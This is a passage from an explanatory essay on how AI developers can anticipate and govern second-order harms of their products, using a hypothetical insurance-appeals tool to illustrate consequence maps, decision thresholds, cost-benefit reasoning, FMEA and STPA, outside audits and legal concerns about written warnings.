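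Another change in the regulation, which has applied since 2 December 2026, bars companies from marketing an AI system in the EU if sexual images of identifiable people without their consent are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A company that foresees this harm and cannot prevent it must therefore not release the system. But the rule covers a first-order harm that red-teamers can test for, and no similar rule exists for most second-order consequences.

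Three other frameworks give teams a place to record indirect effects, but none requires them to trace how one effect leads to another. The "Map" function in the 2023 risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, covers the likelihood and size of a system's impacts on individuals, communities and society. Microsoft's 2022 impact-assessment template has teams list the people a system might harm, including through failure or misuse. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on similar assessments.

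### Which methods do developers use?

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long used structured methods to analyse harms that have not happened yet. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods as "not yet widely used in AI risk assessment". The document came out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its statement rests on expert opinion and three cited works, not on a count of how many developers used each method.

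Bengio and colleagues give a more recent list of methods. To identify risks, developers and researchers use expert consultation, forecasting and scenario planning, among other methods. Two of the most prominent are catalogues of known risks and *threat modelling*, a structured way to work out how a harm could come about. For analysing risks, the list includes the *bowtie*, a diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and safeguards drawn across the connecting lines. The list doesn't include the futures wheel or the pre-mortem. It is only illustrative, so some people may still use them, but they are not standard practice.

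The published safety frameworks of AI companies focus on weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. Most of their thresholds are based on what a model can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. xAI's framework, for example, sets its thresholds using public benchmark scores, but xAI could not have used those scores to estimate how many people would ask for sexualised pictures on X.

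Some companies also write *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues warn that these can't replace a search for ways the system could cause harm, because whoever writes a safety case sets out to defend a conclusion. But a safety case could respond to the consequences on a map. If a map includes "insurers automate their replies", whoever writes the safety case for the appeals tool has to explain why patients who appeal by phone would still get an answer in reasonable time.

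### From an entry to a decision

To influence a release, an entry needs a dated prediction, a test or signal, a threshold, an owner and an agreed response. On the insurance map, the longest chain ran from more appeals to automated replies and then to longer waits for patients without the tool. The team could turn it into this rule:

| Part | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Within a year of launch, the typical wait for an answer to a handwritten appeal rises from 30 days to 60 (21% likely without limits) |
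| Signal | A monthly survey of patients who appealed by phone or post, and the share of insurers' replies that arrive within a day |
| Threshold | A typical wait of more than 40 days, two months in a row |
| Owner | The head of operations, who can act without asking the product team |
| Response | Within two days, cap the number of letters per week and stop expanding to new regions |

The signal is the hardest part. Since insurers don't have to share their records, the company would have to survey patients, perhaps through patients' groups. By the time waits get longer, some patients will already have been harmed, so the team should also watch an earlier step in the chain. If users upload the answers they receive, the company can see how quickly insurers reply. A sudden increase in same-day answers would suggest that insurers have automated.

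Whether there is a reaction to observe also depends on how the company launches the tool. As on Freelancer, a small trial would be spread too thinly to provoke one, so the company could instead offer the tool to everyone in one region and compare waits there with waits elsewhere. This works best where the region has its own insurers, since a national insurer might change its procedures everywhere at once.

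Setting the threshold involves a trade-off between speed and false alarms. Suppose a small survey has a one-in-ten chance each month of showing a typical wait above 40 days even if the tool has no effect, and that the months are independent. If the company acted on a single bad month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If it waited for two bad months in a row, the chance would fall to about 10%, but it would respond a month later when the problem is real. That delay seems acceptable for longer waits, but it would be a poor rule for a harm like the abuse of Grok, which produced millions of images in under two weeks.

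The owner needs the power to act as well as responsibility for watching the numbers. Bengio and colleagues describe Nvidia's framework as requiring a business unit leader to approve a model with the second-highest risk score and an independent committee to approve one with the highest. Song and colleagues say the danger from a worrying discovery depends partly on whether the company has a process for bringing it to senior leaders.

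The team should agree on the response before the launch, because six months later the tool will have loyal users and a sales target, and somebody will argue that a 41-day wait is too close to the 40-day limit to require action. The Code similarly requires companies that follow it to report why they consider a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. A wait of more than 40 days for patients in the first region is one such condition.

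For most second-order consequences, a company can't use a rule like this to decide whether to launch, because the evidence appears only once many people use the product. It can use the rule to decide how widely to launch at first and what must happen before the next step. If the company can find no signal at all, it could keep the cap in place from the first day, and the map would then have changed the release even though nobody could test the entry.

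### When is a map worth its cost?

A map pays for itself if

chance of finding a harm otherwise missed × chance of acting on it × loss avoided > cost of the exercise + cost of false alarms.

As an invented example, suppose the map has a 10% chance of revealing a serious harm that the tests would have missed. If it does, the company has a 30% chance of acting on it, which would prevent a $10 million loss. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.3 × $10 million = $300,000. If the workshop and a year of monitoring cost $100,000, and unnecessary precautions cost another $100,000, the expected net benefit is $100,000.

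Doubling either chance doubles the benefit to $600,000. Most research on consequence mapping is about improving the first chance, with better prompts, more varied groups or AI assistants. The second, the chance that the company acts, may be easier to improve, since naming an owner and agreeing on a response takes a meeting. But a company that acts more often also acts on more false alarms. If doubling the chance of acting also doubles the cost of unnecessary precautions to $200,000, the benefit rises by $300,000 but the net gain rises by $200,000, from $100,000 to $300,000.

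The share of false alarms on a map is a poor measure of the harm they do. About 29 of the 40 entries on the insurance map will probably turn out wrong, but most of these will do no harm, because a wrong entry matters only when it leads to a needless delay, restriction or test. A team can therefore keep a long map if it writes decision rules for only a few entries.

It also matters who bears the loss. If $8 million of the $10 million falls on patients and $2 million on the company, the benefit to the company is 0.1 × 0.3 × $2 million = $60,000, which is less than the $200,000 it would spend. A company that counts only its own losses would therefore skip the exercise, even though patients and the company together would be better off with it. This is the strongest economic argument for a legal requirement, at least for products whose harms fall mainly on people who aren't customers.

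None of the studies of mapping gives an estimate of the first chance. A company could estimate it by counting how many entries in past maps came true but had not shown up in any test. The Code gives developers a reason to keep such records. The safety margin they add to their risk estimates must allow for uncertainty, and one example the Code gives of a source of uncertainty is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

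### What engineers' hazard analysis adds

Safety engineers already have methods for making a possible harm someone's responsibility. The older of the two best known is *failure mode and effects analysis*. Engineers list each part of a system, how it could fail and what the failure would do. In a common version, they score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. If the appeals tool sometimes cites a guideline that doesn't exist, the team might score this 7 for severity, 4 for frequency and 5 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 140.

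This is a good way to find errors in the letters, but it could easily miss the longer waits. No row in the table would describe them, because every part of the tool works as intended when they occur. The cover letters on Freelancer have the same problem.

*Systems-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, starts from losses that people want to avoid. The engineers draw the people, organisations and machines that control or influence each other, including the information each one receives. For every action, they consider what would happen if somebody didn't take it, took it when they shouldn't, took it too early or too late, or stopped too soon. On this view, an accident can happen even when every part works properly, because the parts interact badly.

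In the insurance example, one such action is the weekly cap on letters. The company might impose the cap too late because it doesn't know how long patients wait for answers to phone appeals. It might also lift the cap too soon, because the insurers' backlog takes months to clear after the number of new appeals has fallen. The company therefore needs data on those waits and a rule for when to lift the cap. A futures wheel would probably reveal neither need, since it traces effects without showing who could control them.

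STPA still depends on where the engineers draw the boundary. If they include only the company, its model and its users, they will miss the longer waits just as the older method does. A team could use a futures wheel first to find that insurers belong in the diagram, and then apply STPA to the two or three most serious chains.

Bengio and colleagues list STPA among the methods that researchers have applied to AI, and Touzet and colleagues explain how to adapt both methods to advanced systems. These adaptations are useful, but they don't remove the uncertainty about how people will react. Touzet and colleagues also point out that developers can't inspect an AI model's inner workings as engineers can inspect a machine they designed, so even the technical part of the analysis is less certain.

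### Who should judge the risk?

A developer has an interest in finding its own product safe enough to release. Bengio and colleagues report that no established mechanism exists to check, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* that deciding which risks are acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement. They say neither the safety team nor its managers should make the moral judgement alone, because it depends on what society as a whole finds acceptable.

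Many experts favour outside scrutiny. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. The share who agreed varied with the kind of risk:

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work |
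|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |

Even for the kind of risk where support was weakest, 70% of the experts thought that assessments before release would help. This is somewhat encouraging for diffuse harms, such as damage to democracy, that no single test can detect. But the survey defined these assessments mainly in terms of misuse and dangerous capabilities, so the experts were not endorsing consequence maps. They also had to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well, and that competent regulators would oversee it. These conditions may be harder to achieve than the measures themselves. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry.

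Touzet and colleagues outline a division of work in which developers model the risks because they know the system, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Auditing a consequence map could be a fairly small job. Someone outside the product team could check whether the map includes people who will never use the product, whether each serious entry has a signal and an owner, and whether the company did what it had promised. The Code generally requires outside evaluators for tests of an AI model, but a company could meet that requirement without showing them its full list of risks.

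An outside reviewer has weaknesses too. Someone who reviews twenty companies may know little about how any one insurer handles appeals, so they would need to talk to people such as the former claims handler. A reviewer may also hesitate to upset a company that pays them. The regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the reviewer.

### Would it become a box-ticking exercise?

A consequence map could easily become a formality. A team under pressure might copy the last product's map, rate every entry "low" and file it. The "low" ratings that X and xAI gave before the Grok scandal show how little such a label can mean. Legal requirements alone don't prevent this, as environmental assessments show. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found uneven compliance with AI companies' earlier voluntary commitments.

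Gipiškis and colleagues recommend checklists because even careful experts forget things, but they warn that no list is complete. Checklists become dangerous when people check only that the form was completed. A reviewer can make this less likely by asking what changed because of the map. If nothing changed for ten releases in a row, the company should stop holding the workshops unless its products were unusually harmless.

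Requiring an owner, a threshold and a response for fewer entries would also help. Filling these in for all 40 entries on the insurance map would take days, and people would be tempted to copy answers. The team could do it properly for the three entries with the greatest expected harm and keep the rest as a list to reread every few months.

### Are written warnings a legal risk?

Lawyers may advise a team not to write down that its product could hurt people, because a court could later read the document as proof that the company knew. The concern is reasonable, since the Canadian privacy regulator quoted xAI's own assessment when it described how the company had handled the risk of deepfakes. A map is most damaging when it lists a harm that the company has no record of acting on.

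But keeping no record does not protect a company. The EU's new rule on sexual images depends on whether the outcome was reasonably foreseeable, so a provider can't escape it by leaving the harm off the map. Under a test like that, a dated record of the warning, the precaution and the reason for choosing it could help the company defend itself. Courts elsewhere may treat such records differently. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear how well existing liability law fits AI, partly because it's hard to trace a harm to one design decision.

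Legislators could make teams less afraid to write down their concerns. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A similar principle for consequence maps would encourage frank entries, as long as it protected only the act of writing a warning and not a decision to ignore it. Without some protection, teams may discuss their worst concerns aloud and record only the mild ones. A later reviewer would then conclude that nobody had foreseen a harm, when someone had warned of it and been overruled.

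### How much time does it take?

The workshop needn't delay a release. A team can draw a map in an afternoon, while the Code suggests at least 20 business days for each set of model tests for most systemic risks. Ideally, the team should draw the map before testing begins, because it may show that the planned tests leave out an important way of using the product.

Acting on the map can delay a release. Launching the appeals tool in one region first might postpone the national launch by six months, and during that time some patients elsewhere would give up on treatment that the tool could have won for them. A competitor might meanwhile launch nationwide, in which case insurers would automate anyway and the delay would achieve little. The team should add these consequences to the same map by drawing a second wheel with "we delay the national launch by six months" in the middle.

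A delay makes the most sense when the harm would be hard to reverse and the company expects to learn something while it waits. The regional launch meets both conditions, because insurers that have dismissed their appeals staff won't quickly rehire them, and the survey would show whether waits are growing. A six-month delay without a survey would harm patients just as much and leave the company no better informed.
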